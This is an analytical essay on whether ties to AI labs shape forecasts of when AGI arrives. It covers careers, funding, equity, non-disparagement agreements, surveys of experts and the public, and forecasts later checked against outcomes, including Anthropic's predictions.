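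### Careers in both directions

Several people have worked both at a lab and on forecasts or the measurements forecasters use. Others went from forecasting into the AI business.

| Person | Work in the AI industry | Work on forecasts or evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Researcher in OpenAI's governance division, 2022–2024 | Leads the AI Futures Project |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI researcher, 2017–2021; now on the board of the OpenAI Foundation | Helped with Cotra's report; founded ARC in 2021 |
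| Beth Barnes | OpenAI researcher before she joined ARC | Led the ARC team that became METR |
| Holden Karnofsky | Joined OpenAI's board in 2017 and Anthropic's staff in January 2025 | Drove the timelines research at Open Philanthropy |
| Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil | Founded the start-up Mechanize in April 2025 | Worked at Epoch AI until then |

A former employee's knowledge of unreleased models goes out of date quickly. If time horizons double every four months, they double six times in two years, so the best model someone saw before leaving two years ago has about one sixty-fourth the time horizon of its present-day equivalent. Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, may still know a lot about how a lab makes decisions and how its managers talk about AGI, but his inside knowledge of particular models can't explain why he changed his forecast dates in 2026.

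When someone later joins a lab, it can be hard to tell from their job history whether their views led them there or years of contact persuaded them. Karnofsky had spent years working on the risks of advanced AI before he joined Anthropic, where he already had family, so his history fits both explanations equally well.

Mechanize shows how easily outsiders can misread a forecaster's affiliations. The company builds simulated workplaces, benchmarks and training data to help automate all ordinary labour. When it launched, some people in the effective altruism community, which had helped fund Epoch, felt that money meant for AI safety had gone to people who would now speed AI up. Others replied that Epoch had never been a safety organisation, and that Mechanize's founders had been openly sceptical of the usual arguments about AI risk. Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, said that his staff held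 a range of views, and that *AI 2027* had relied heavily on Epoch's work even though he disagreed with its perspective. Sorting forecasters by employer would therefore have grouped together people with very different beliefs.

It would also have given the wrong idea of Erdil's dates. He has a direct financial interest in automation, and labs are natural customers for his company's products, but he has argued for timelines of several decades. If a stake in AI reliably led to early forecasts, we would expect his to be early. Still, his view doesn't clearly go against his interests, because a founder who expects decades of gradual automation also expects decades of demand for training data. His late dates may also have come first and shaped the kind of company he started.

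### Contracts and shares

Before Mechanize, Besiroglu had to explain Epoch's ties to OpenAI. In November 2024 Epoch released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI. The next month OpenAI announced a striking score on it for its new model, o3. Epoch disclosed only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. OpenAI owned the problems and had the solutions to most of them, which many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known. Besiroglu said that a contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

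Benchmark scores matter to timelines because forecasters extrapolate from them. A forecaster who saw o3's result in December 2024 might have assumed the test was independent of OpenAI, when OpenAI had commissioned it and held most of the answers. The score therefore deserved somewhat less weight than the same result on a test OpenAI had never seen, but for a few weeks nobody outside the arrangement could make that adjustment. The arrangement doesn't show that OpenAI cheated or that the score was wrong.

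Shares give people a longer-lasting interest. Karnofsky has said publicly that his wife owns significant equity in Anthropic and also has equity in OpenAI. He has declined to give the amounts. In 2023 he said she had made a pledge, which wasn't legally binding, to donate 80% of her Anthropic shares, but had pledged none of her OpenAI shares. When someone suggested that few people stood to lose more from a pause in AI development, he answered that selling was his wife's decision, and that she would lose important voting rights if she sold or donated all the shares.

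Karnofsky accepted that this conflict of interest might affect his views. But he objected when people inferred from his marriage that he agreed with Anthropic on a particular question, and said they had been wrong more than once. His objection is fair, because readers can tell from a spouse's shares which conclusions would be profitable, but not which ones the person holds.

Open Philanthropy has also funded groups that gather other people's forecasts, including AI Impacts, the group behind Grace's surveys of AI researchers, and the Forecasting Research Institute. Almost all the estimates that outsiders use to check the Bay Area's dates therefore depend partly on a funder that was close to OpenAI. The institute's panel hasn't produced early dates, even if the funder wanted them. Funding may have more subtly influenced which questions the surveys asked, since repeated surveys about the date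 of AGI exist in part because a funder considered the date important.

### Shared offices, dinners and conferences

In late 2025 the Guardian reported on an office block in Berkeley where METR, Redwood Research and the AI Futures Project all work. None of them is a frontier lab, so the building mainly connects independent groups with one another. The AI Futures Project also uses METR's time horizons in its forecasts. If staff of both organisations expect AGI soon, they agree partly because they use the same measurements, and may also agree partly because they see each other at work.

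Alexander wrote that monthly dinners held by AI Impacts had become "a nexus of the Bay Area AI scene". People who go to such dinners could easily pick up one another's forecast dates. The dinners were much less likely to affect the results of Grace's survey, even though it was run from within that scene, because she invited researchers by email based on their papers at leading conferences. In 2022, 17% of those she contacted took part.

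The Curve, a conference in Berkeley, deliberately brings together people who disagree about AI. Cotra helped with the first one while on sabbatical. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, many participants at the 2025 conference expected AGI soon. Kokotajlo ran a role-playing exercise, and Nate Soares, who thinks that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, gave a talk. Gary Marcus spoke on a panel, but outright sceptics were less well represented. The newsletter's author took part in Kokotajlo's exercise and still believed afterwards that human-level AI was not very close. This is a weak test of social influence, because he is a journalist with an established opinion and attended for only a weekend, whereas someone who lives in Berkeley meets the same people all year.

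### What lab staff say in private

The journalist Jasmine Sun told Qureshi in a June 2026 podcast interview that she had talked with researchers from frontier labs off the record, for an hour at a time. Some were friends, some acquaintances and some strangers. Among other things, she asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old with B grades and no great interest in AI.

Almost all of them said they had no idea, and many called it a scary time. The vast majority of people Sun knows in the industry think AI will displace workers on a large scale within a few years and that the young will have an especially hard time. She found this expectation among libertarians, leftists and people with no interest in politics.

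Sun's account of these conversations makes it more likely that most of the researchers mean what they say about fast timelines and aren't just marketing. If they were repeating a company line to please investors, they would have little reason to keep it up with a friend who had promised not to quote them, and at least some would probably have admitted that the public claims were overblown.

Sun's interviewees could be sincere and still share the same error. They differed in their politics, but they worked at a handful of companies, read much the same material and could have taken their expectations from one another. Sun also said that people in San Francisco's AI research community live in such insular circles that they don't notice how unappealing their idea of utopia is to the wider public. Most Americans want to work, for instance, while her acquaintances look forward to endless leisure.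 This suggests that some shared assumptions in the group go unchallenged, although the mistake here is about what the public wants rather than the speed of AI.

Sun's interviews also have limits as data. She didn't choose people at random, nobody else can check what they said, and she didn't ask them when they expected AGI. A researcher could expect AI to wipe out many office jobs by 2029 and still think AGI, as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it, was twenty years away.

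Sun's editors nearly always ask her whether claims about AI are just marketing. To check, she speaks to people at companies and universities, in both political parties and in policy, and to independent experts. If many of these groups agree about a risk, she thinks it is probably not hype. This is good practice as long as the groups have separate evidence.

### Access under agreement

When Anthropic gave METR access in 2026, METR could name the company, publish an estimate with an error range and tell readers that Anthropic had redacted evidence. But someone who hears from lab staff over dinner that progress has doubled usually can't name the speaker, and may not know how the speaker defined progress.

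A lab that grants formal access decides whom to admit and what they may see, and it can refuse to invite an evaluator back. It may have less control over informal contact. An employee might tell a friend that a project has failed, which the company has little reason to announce. But employees are still bound by confidentiality, and the friend couldn't publish the remark without exposing the employee.

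Karnofsky's weekly visits to OpenAI fall between the two. He had a recognised role and Open Philanthropy announced the arrangement, but he was there to oversee and advise OpenAI, and he owed it discretion as a board member. He could use what he learned when thinking about timelines, but could not tell readers what it was.

Confidentiality agreements generally cover both good and bad news, so a former employee cannot say whether a training method worked. The person can usually still publish a forecast date, which may reflect secret facts that readers cannot assess.

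Promises not to criticise a company are worse, because they suppress only unfavourable evidence. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign such a promise for life, and told them they could lose equity they had already earned if they refused. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. Kokotajlo refused to sign, and said the shares he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth. After Vox reported on the terms, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested equity, and released most former employees from the promise.

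Suppose ten people leave a lab and four of them think it exaggerates its progress. If half of each group sign a promise not to criticize the lab, all six satisfied people can still speak, but only two of the four critics can. An outsider who hears from all eight who can speak will find that 25% think the lab exaggerates, when the true figure is 40%. If the promise is secret, the outsider can't correct for it.

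Kokotajlo's refusal makes it hard to believe that he publishes early dates to help OpenAI, since he was prepared to give up most of his wealth to be able to criticise the company. The refusal shows that he is sincere and independent of OpenAI's wishes, but he could still hold a mistaken view of AI progress that he formed while working there.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, also left the company in 2024, after a second stint there. Understanding AI reported that in October 2025 he rejected the slogan that 2025 was "the year of agents" and said agents would take a decade. He thought the need to raise money had led AI leaders to make unrealistic promises. Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder was then around the end of the 2020s. The two men had left the same lab within months of each other and drawn very different conclusions, though they weren't forecasting quite the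 same thing. Their employment records show that both had access to OpenAI's private information and were exposed to its optimism, but not what either man saw or heard there, or how much of it he believed.

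## Surveys of deference and of lab employees' forecasts

Surveys cover more people than a comparison of two former employees who disagree, which can't show how working at a lab usually affects a forecast. One survey asked readers of AI forecasts whose dates they adopt. Others asked employees of AI companies, economists, academics, superforecasters and the public the same forecasting questions.

### Whose dates people borrow

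Clarke's survey of deference ran in October 2022 and was answered by 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong. On these websites, people interested in effective altruism and AI risk publish and debate essays. Respondents named, in order, the three people or sources they deferred to most on AI timelines. Those who relied on their own judgment could name themselves.

Respondents named themselves and Ajeya Cotra most often, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Kokotajlo, Christiano, Karnofsky and Eliezer Yudkowsky came next, each with at least about twice as many mentions as anyone further down the list. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. Giving extra points for first choices changed the order only slightly. One commenter was surprised that so few people deferred to Metaculus or to Grace's surveys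 of AI researchers, which combine far more opinions than any individual can.

Of the five people respondents deferred to most, all but Yudkowsky had close ties to OpenAI, so those four would be the likeliest to spread lab optimism through deference. But Cotra's median forecast in 2022 was 2040, so the many people who deferred to her were hardly adopting a lab executive's forecast.

The survey's analysts also grouped people whose views rest on similar assumptions or arguments. They put Cotra, her report, Christiano and Karnofsky into an Open Philanthropy cluster, put Yudkowsky with MIRI, and left Kokotajlo on his own. They acknowledged that the grouping was a judgment call, but it matters because forecasts with correlated errors add less information than independent ones. If n equally good forecasts have errors with a correlation of ρ, their average is as informative as n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]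 independent forecasts. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but if it were 0.8, consulting Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky would be equivalent to consulting about 1.15 independent forecasters.

Anyone could take part, so the 91 respondents were probably more interested in the subject than most forum users. People with their own views may have been especially keen to take part, because having an "inside view" carries some prestige in these circles. Anonymity wouldn't fully solve this, since people may also dislike admitting to themselves that they don't have one. One reader suggested that the results show whom people *claim* to defer to.

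The distinction between deferring and judging for oneself was also unclear. Someone who spent an afternoon with Cotra's model, changed two of its inputs and got 2036 could honestly have answered either "myself" or "Cotra". If many such people chose "myself", deference was more common than the answers suggest. Respondents also ranked their sources without weighting them, so someone who followed Cotra almost completely gave the same answer as someone who leaned towards her slightly.

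The answers date from a few weeks before ChatGPT came out, and well before *AI 2027* and METR's time horizons. They are decent evidence that a few well-connected people had a large influence on forum readers in 2022. They are much weaker evidence about whether people who publish forecasts copy one another, because probably few of the 91 respondents were publishing forecasts.

### AI company employees beside everyone else

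Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents divided 100% among three descriptions of what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030.

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day.
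- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and can finish years of research in months or even days.

The survey covers only AI's abilities, whether or not anyone has adopted them. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today. Karger and colleagues combine the company employees with the policy researchers in most of their results.

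| Group | Respondents | Slow, average | Moderate, average | Rapid, average | Middle half of answers for slow | Middle half of answers for rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company employees and policy researchers | 52 | 38% | 46% | 16% | 17–60% | 5–20% |
| Economists | 69 | 39% | 47% | 14% | 17–60% | 7–20% |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 45% | 42% | 13% | 30–66% | 5–15% |
| General public | 401 | 41% | 41% | 18% | 20–60% | 5–25% |

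The groups' average probabilities for slow progress differ by at most seven percentage points, but the middle half of answers within the combined group of employees and policy researchers spans more than 40 points. If individual answers have a standard deviation of about 28 points, which roughly fits the spreads in the table, group membership accounts for only about 1% of the variation in answers. The public, which has the least contact with the labs, gave rapid progress the highest average probability.

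Economists and people who work on AI differ more about the economic effects of rapid AI progress. Asked to assume such progress by 2030, the median economist expected the American economy to grow by 3.5% a year in the late 2040s. The median for employees and policy researchers was 5.3%. Private information explains this gap poorly, because employees can learn little from an unreleased model about how fast hospitals and factories will reorganise over twenty years. Economists often wrote that electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. People who work on AI may give that history too little weight, or economists may give it too much.

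The economists also disagreed among themselves more about AI's effects than about its progress. Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about the effects of a given level of AI accounted for 16% of the variation in the economists' forecasts of growth up to 2030, while disagreement about which level would arrive accounted for 0.3%. Most of the rest was each economist's own uncertainty. These figures may exaggerate the contrast, since two people who both imagine "rapid" progress can have different AI capabilities in mind. Still, they suggest that people who share a timeline can expect very different futures.

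### Who answered

These results are weak evidence about frontier labs in particular. Karger and colleagues sent roughly 2,200 invitations to AI company staff, counting some people twice. Thirty people completed the survey, and 27 of them met the criteria. The survey took eight hours on average and paid $100 an hour, which is unlikely to attract busy engineers working on frontier models. Most of the invitations went through a list of heavily funded AI companies, and a company can raise a lot of money without training frontier models. The 27 may therefore include few frontier lab employees.

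Combining lab employees with policy researchers could also hide a difference between them. The average of 16% for rapid progress could mean that both groups said 16% or, for example, that the employees said 26% and the policy researchers said 5%.

Even separate averages for the two groups would be imprecise. With a standard deviation of 28 points, the difference between the averages of 27 employees and 25 policy researchers has a standard error of 28 × √(1/27 + 1/25), or about 8 points. The gap would have to be about 15 points for us to be confident that it wasn't due to chance.

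The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is larger and surveys the same people every month. It began in June 2025 and is due to run for three years. Murphy and colleagues recruited 76 industry experts, 76 computer scientists, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. Twenty of the industry experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

In the panel's first three surveys, the four kinds of expert gave similar forecasts. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of groups, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. A few of the differences may therefore be real, but there are too few for a general divide between industry and academia. Lab leaders were then predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. If employees simply adopted their leaders' dates, the industry experts' forecasts should have differed more from the other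 groups', although only about a quarter of the industry experts worked at those five companies.

A later survey gives weak evidence of a gap. In February 2026 the panel answered a shortened version of Karger and colleagues' questions. The median probability of rapid progress was 23% among industry experts and policy researchers, again grouped together, and 15% among computer scientists, just over half of whom had been professors when the panel began. We would expect a difference in this direction if closeness to the labs shortened timelines. But policy researchers outnumbered industry experts when the panel was recruited. The answers also overlap heavily, with the middle half running from 12% to 30% in the combined group and from 10% to 25% among computer scientists.

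Economists on the panel gave rapid progress a median probability of 20%, twice the figure from the economists in Karger and colleagues' sample. The panel answered slightly later on average and included different people. Whatever the reason for the gap, the two samples of economists differed by more than economists and AI experts did within either survey.

Superforecasters have few professional reasons to share the labs' optimism, but they mostly agreed with the experts too. In the first three surveys, their forecasts were statistically indistinguishable from the experts' in 69% of cases, and they predicted less progress in 26%. Working at a lab can't explain why their forecasts were so close to the experts'.

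### The trouble with the scenario question

When the panel's first results appeared in November 2025, a forum user objected that even the "slow" scenario was ambitious. It included robots that could load a dishwasher and AI that could plan and book a family holiday as well as a good travel agent. Respondents who expected less had no option that matched their view. One of the panel's researchers replied that people were choosing the closest match, so "slow" also covered anything slower. He added that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived. His reply answers the complaint about missing options, but two panelists can both answer 40% and mean quite different things if one thinks "slow" describes the present and the other thinks it describes something close to AGI.

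A more technical objection was that the answers measured expected shares of votes, not probabilities. Panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute at first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But one expert might feel sure that AI will end up on the border between moderate and rapid, so that 30% of the panel will call it rapid. Another might see a 30% chance of a change so dramatic that everyone will call it rapid, and a 70% chance that nobody will. Both could reasonably answer 30%, although only the second thinks unmistakably rapid progress is possible.

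The Forecasting Research Institute accepted this and corrected its wording. A commenter on its post *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* thanked the institute for revising both the report and the post, and credited a forum user called titotal with a full explanation of the error. Karger and colleagues did ask for probabilities, but these were also about which scenario a panel of experts would choose.

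Because the surveys ask everyone to predict the same panel's verdict, they may understate how much the groups disagree. An engineer who expects rapid progress, but thinks the economists on the panel will be reluctant to call it that, should give a lower figure than their own belief, while an economist who expects slow progress, but thinks the engineers are easily impressed, should give a higher one. Their answers will then be closer together than their beliefs.

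### Disagreement when both sides assume the same facts

Asking two groups to suppose that the same thing has happened can help explain why their forecasts differ. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried this in 2025 with ten superforecasters and eight people who had experience in AI research or AI forecasting. They asked whether AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029, meaning that "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

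The AI forecasters gave this a median probability of 20% and the superforecasters 8%. When both groups imagined that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the AI forecasters' median barely changed, to 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose to 18%. Much of the original gap therefore seems to have come from disagreement about whether AI would become that capable. Early access to a lab's work could help a forecaster judge this, so someone with that access might reasonably have held the higher figure before the superforecasters did. But misplaced confidence in AI would also have produced the 20% figure.

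Shared assumptions did much less to reduce disagreement about what would happen to the world. The participants also considered four extreme events, including disasters on the scale of Covid-19 and a doubling of the world's energy use within a year. The AI forecasters' median probability was above 18% for each event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap stayed wide even when both groups assumed that progress had tripled in speed. News about an unreleased model would not close such a gap, because the two groups draw different conclusions from the same news.

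Eighteen people is a tiny sample, and METR warns that some of the medians are fragile because participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude. The AI forecasters were also chosen for their experience rather than their ties to labs.

### Selection before there were frontier labs to blame

A much older survey found a larger gap. For *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013. They asked respondents to assume that machines could already do most human jobs as well as a typical person, and to estimate the chance that machines would greatly surpass everyone in most professions within another 30 years. The median answer was 90% among people who had attended conferences on AGI and 50% among the most-cited AI researchers. It was 60% among attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI and 55% among members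 of the Greek association for AI. For a jump within two years, the AGI group said 15% and the most-cited researchers said 5%.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed at the time, so their optimism can't have caused the gap. Selection is the obvious explanation, since people who thought AGI was a distraction had little reason to attend conferences about it. The attendees may also have persuaded one another. The question was about what would follow human-level AI rather than when it would arrive, but the answers show that people interested in AGI already had unusual expectations.

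Even loose selection can produce a gap between lab employees' forecasts and those of other researchers. Suppose half of all researchers expect AGI in 2035 and half in 2055. If 10% of the first half and 2% of the second join labs, lab employees' average forecast will be about 2038 and everyone else's about 2045.

Suppose instead that all 1,000 started out expecting 2045, and the 60 who joined labs later moved to 2038. They might have seen an unreleased model that justified the change, or they might have seen nothing special and been swayed by a year among enthusiastic colleagues. In either case, a survey taken afterwards would show an average of 2038 for lab employees and 2045 for everyone else, just as it would if the people who joined had expected 2038 all along. The gap is about equally likely under information, hype and selection, so we can't use it to distinguish them, however many people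 we survey.

Forecasts made before people joined a lab would at least help to identify selection. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists selection bias among the weaknesses of expert surveys. It suggests that surveying the same people repeatedly, as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel does, may help to separate real changes of mind from noise. The panel could include forecasts from some people both before and after they join a lab, but probably not many. If 3% of its 263 experts outside industry joined a lab each year, the panel would have about 24 such people after three years, all of whom would have been exposed to the same public news as everyone else.

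### How much a small gap tells us

A small gap is evidence against all three explanations, since under each, lab employees' forecasts would usually differ from other people's. The strength of that evidence depends on the survey. Suppose there is a 70% chance of a large gap if working at a lab is linked to people's forecasts in any of these ways, and a 10% chance if it isn't. If a perfect survey found only a small gap, the likelihood ratio would be 0.3/0.9, or one third. Someone who started at even odds should then think a link 25% likely.

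A survey of a few dozen people would miss some large gaps and find others that aren't there. Perhaps it would find a large gap 45% of the time if there is a link and 15% if there isn't. Finding a small gap would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.55/0.85, or about 0.65, and the same person should drop only to 39%. Karger and colleagues' results are closer to this second case.

Opposite effects can also offset each other. Lab employees might start with dates five years earlier than everyone else's because of selection, then add four years to their dates after watching projects fail. A survey would show only a one-year gap, which wouldn't reveal either effect.

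Alternatively, hype from the labs may have influenced everyone's forecasts. 80,000 Hours found that all five types of expert it reviewed had shortened their estimates in recent years. Public evidence of faster progress would explain this well, but so would frequent, confident interviews with lab executives, which economists and the public can watch as easily as people in San Francisco can. If hype spreads through the news, comparing lab employees with other people won't detect its effect, because the comparison group has heard it too.

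Another limitation is that these surveys sort people by profession rather than by the ties that critics worry about. A policy researcher who lives with an OpenAI engineer, or who worked at Anthropic until last year, counts as a policy researcher. The panel's policy group even includes staff of Epoch AI, whose contract with OpenAI caused controversy over FrontierMath. If friendships and past jobs matter as much as a current salary, some people in the comparison groups have the ties whose effect we want to measure, and the surveys will understate the gap between people with such ties and people without them.

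## Forecasts that have come due

Surveys that don't ask about friendships and past jobs can't settle whether ties to labs change people's forecasts, but comparing forecasts with outcomes is another test. If ties give people private information, those people should have predicted recent events better than everyone else, mostly on questions about the next year or so. Many short-term forecasts from 2025 can now be checked, along with some dates that the labs announced.

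### The AI Digest survey

AI Digest, which publishes explainers and demonstrations of AI, worked with the AI Futures Project to survey 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 about where AI would stand at the end of 2025. In *AI 2025 Forecasts*, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) said they promoted the survey on Twitter, a mailing list and their own networks, so most respondents probably already followed the debate about AI risk. Epoch AI, which analysed the results, reported that 73% claimed professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers, by 2030.

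| Question | Level given in the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems (1 = an expert's reference solution) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 55% (72% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
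| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

If these forecasters had absorbed the labs' hype, their AI forecasts should have been too high. Only one of the five benchmark forecasts, the one for SWE-bench Verified, clearly was. The Cybench forecast was 20 points too low, and the forecasters expected barely half the revenue that the companies went on to earn.

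The revenue forecast started from an outdated figure, because the survey's number for OpenAI was from August 2024. Epoch thinks the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Even a correct starting figure would have left many forecasts too low, because many respondents who explained their answers assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year. Tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion, and revenue grew almost fivefold. Only 58% of the respondents who gave an 80% confidence range included the correct answer in it.

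They did overestimate how much the public would worry about technology. People who spend their days discussing AI risk could easily make this mistake, much as Sun's acquaintances misjudged what other Americans want. But a forecaster can be wrong about public opinion and still be right about AI.

Respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its own models. Their median answers were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the organisers ruled that all three rises happened. The average Brier score for those answers is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. The weapons question accounts for most of that score and was also the most debatable. OpenAI replaced its rating scheme in April 2025, and Binksmith and colleagues had expected in May to declare that question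 void. Without it, the average score is 0.14.

### Early believers, late believers and famous names

The survey asked respondents about their timelines, the risk they saw and their years of experience in AI. Those background questions didn't cover employer or location, so nobody can use the data to compare people near the labs with people far from them.

Comparing people with early and late timelines is only a loose substitute for comparing forecasters with and without close lab ties. On the five benchmarks, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 averaged −0.014, and those who expected it later averaged 0.059. Higher scores are better, and the leaderboard runs from about −6 to 2. Epoch AI found no statistically significant difference between the groups (p = 0.39). That p-value implies a 95% interval from roughly 0.09 in favour of the early group to 0.24 in favour of the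 late one, so the early group may have done slightly better or worse, but it is unlikely to have had a large advantage.

Several participants who gave their names had ties to a lab. Cotra came third. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists the ranks of its own staff: Jonas Vollmer came 10th of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Kokotajlo 41st. Vollmer's venture capital firm had invested early in Anthropic, and Kokotajlo had left OpenAI that year. The chance that three randomly chosen participants would all finish in the top 41 is about one in a thousand.

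Ties to AI labs are only one possible reason for those ranks. All three men worked for a group that forecasts AI and helped create the survey. Their colleague Lifland kept his own rank anonymous because he chose the scoring method and ruled on the outcomes. Peter Wildeford, who regularly ranks at the top of forecasting leaderboards, came 14th, which suggests that practice also helps.

The staff did well on Cybench, where progress beat most forecasts, and on public concern, which rose less than most people expected. Vollmer did worst on SWE-bench Verified, and Kokotajlo and Larsen did worst on RE-Bench, both by overestimating progress. Those benchmarks test programming and machine learning research, which AI has to master for *AI 2027* to come true. The clearest overestimates by people close to the labs therefore concerned the abilities on which their early dates depend. Kokotajlo and Larsen's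 miss on RE-Bench may be smaller than it looks, because the official result came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and nobody had tested two strong rival models.

The organisers repeated the survey for 2026 and closed it on 25 January. Its questions concern the end of the year, so there are no final results yet. In January, Cotra forecast that the longest 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by December, but a month later she conceded in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that this was too low.

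### What early news of o3 was worth

OpenAI announced its o3 model while the 2025 survey was open, after 138 people had answered and before another 275 did. OpenAI said o3 had scored about 24% on FrontierMath, where the previous best was 2%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast before the announcement was about 30 points below the eventual result, and the median afterwards was about 10 points above it. The overall median of 40% was very close to the result only because it combined the two groups.

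An OpenAI employee who knew o3's score in early December, or a friend who heard about it, could have made the same adjustment before everyone else. On this question, that would have cut the typical error from 30 points to 10. This is a rare case where we can estimate the value of private information. The advantage would have lasted only weeks, until OpenAI published the score.

The people who heard the news then overreacted to it. Epoch's own analyst admits to the same mistake. In May 2025 he expected scores to clearly pass 50% by the end of the year, and he thought even 75% was a reasonable forecast. Epoch had built the test, so he knew the problems as well as anyone. OpenAI's figure was also somewhat high. When Epoch ran o3 itself, the best score was 18.7%. A forecaster who heard OpenAI's figure early would therefore have received real information, but with some exaggeration.

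### Amodei on code

Dario Amodei has made some of the most specific predictions of any lab leader. In 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of code sometime between June and September of that year and might be writing essentially all of it by about March 2026. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, Ryan Greenblatt judged that the 90% forecast had not come true, though he called the situation somewhat complicated.

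The second deadline is harder to judge. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's Claude Code, said that AI now generated "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). If so, Amodei's forecast came true early at his own company. But in June, three months after the deadline, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) claimed only that AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies, which could mean 60% or 95%. Both statements come from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, and neither covers the rest of the software industry. Amodei was right that AI would soon write a great deal of code, but he missed his first deadline and met the second at a few companies at best.

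Greenblatt also doubted that the share of code written by AI mattered much. When he wrote, AI was probably producing most of the code that Anthropic kept, yet staff thought it made them only 20–40% faster. Both can be true because engineers do more than type code. If an engineer spends 30% of the week typing code and AI cuts that to nothing, the same work takes 70% of the time, which makes the engineer about 43% faster (1/0.7 ≈ 1.43). A lab could therefore have AI write all its code and still need most of its engineers.

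At Davos in January 2026, Amodei made a stronger claim, that AI was six to 12 months from handling most software engineering from start to finish. That period ends in January 2027. The forecast looks doubtful, given the figures that Naam takes from OpenAI and Google. AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google. Anthropic hasn't released comparable data.

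### Anthropic's date for powerful AI

In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Amodei had described this as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said in September 2025 that the company still held roughly this view.

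Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, made Anthropic's prediction testable. He reasoned that the system Anthropic predicted could do virtually all AI research without human help, almost any research job at a given company that can be done remotely, and the vast majority of remote office work. If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, he will count the prediction as false. He gave it about a 6% chance of coming true and assumed that Anthropic meant something like 50%.

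He also worked backwards from March 2027 to see what would have to happen first. He shortened the *AI 2027* timeline to 60% of its original length.

| Date | Speed of Anthropic's research engineers, compared with working without AI | Engineering tasks that AI usually completes |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | One day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Many months |
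| December 2026 | No longer needed for engineering | Virtually all |

Measured by task length, Anthropic's prediction is well behind this schedule. Naam cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, that the best models can now finish tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Greenblatt suggested halving benchmark figures to approximate real work inside a lab. If Todd's figure refers to 50% success, halving it gives 15 to 20 hours, or about two working days, which the schedule places between March and June.

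In April 2026, Anthropic's employees reported a fourfold speed-up in coding, which was already beyond the level forecast for June. But the factor of 2 that Kokotajlo used in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) was only just past the level forecast for March.

AI has done better at mathematics than almost anyone expected. Amodei's description included proving unsolved theorems and writing extremely good novels. In late November 2026, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. But he finds that AIs are still remarkably bad at writing. A week earlier, in *AI #195*, he was alarmed by the pace of progress but thought that superintelligent AI researchers had not yet arrived and might or might not arrive within a year if trends continued.

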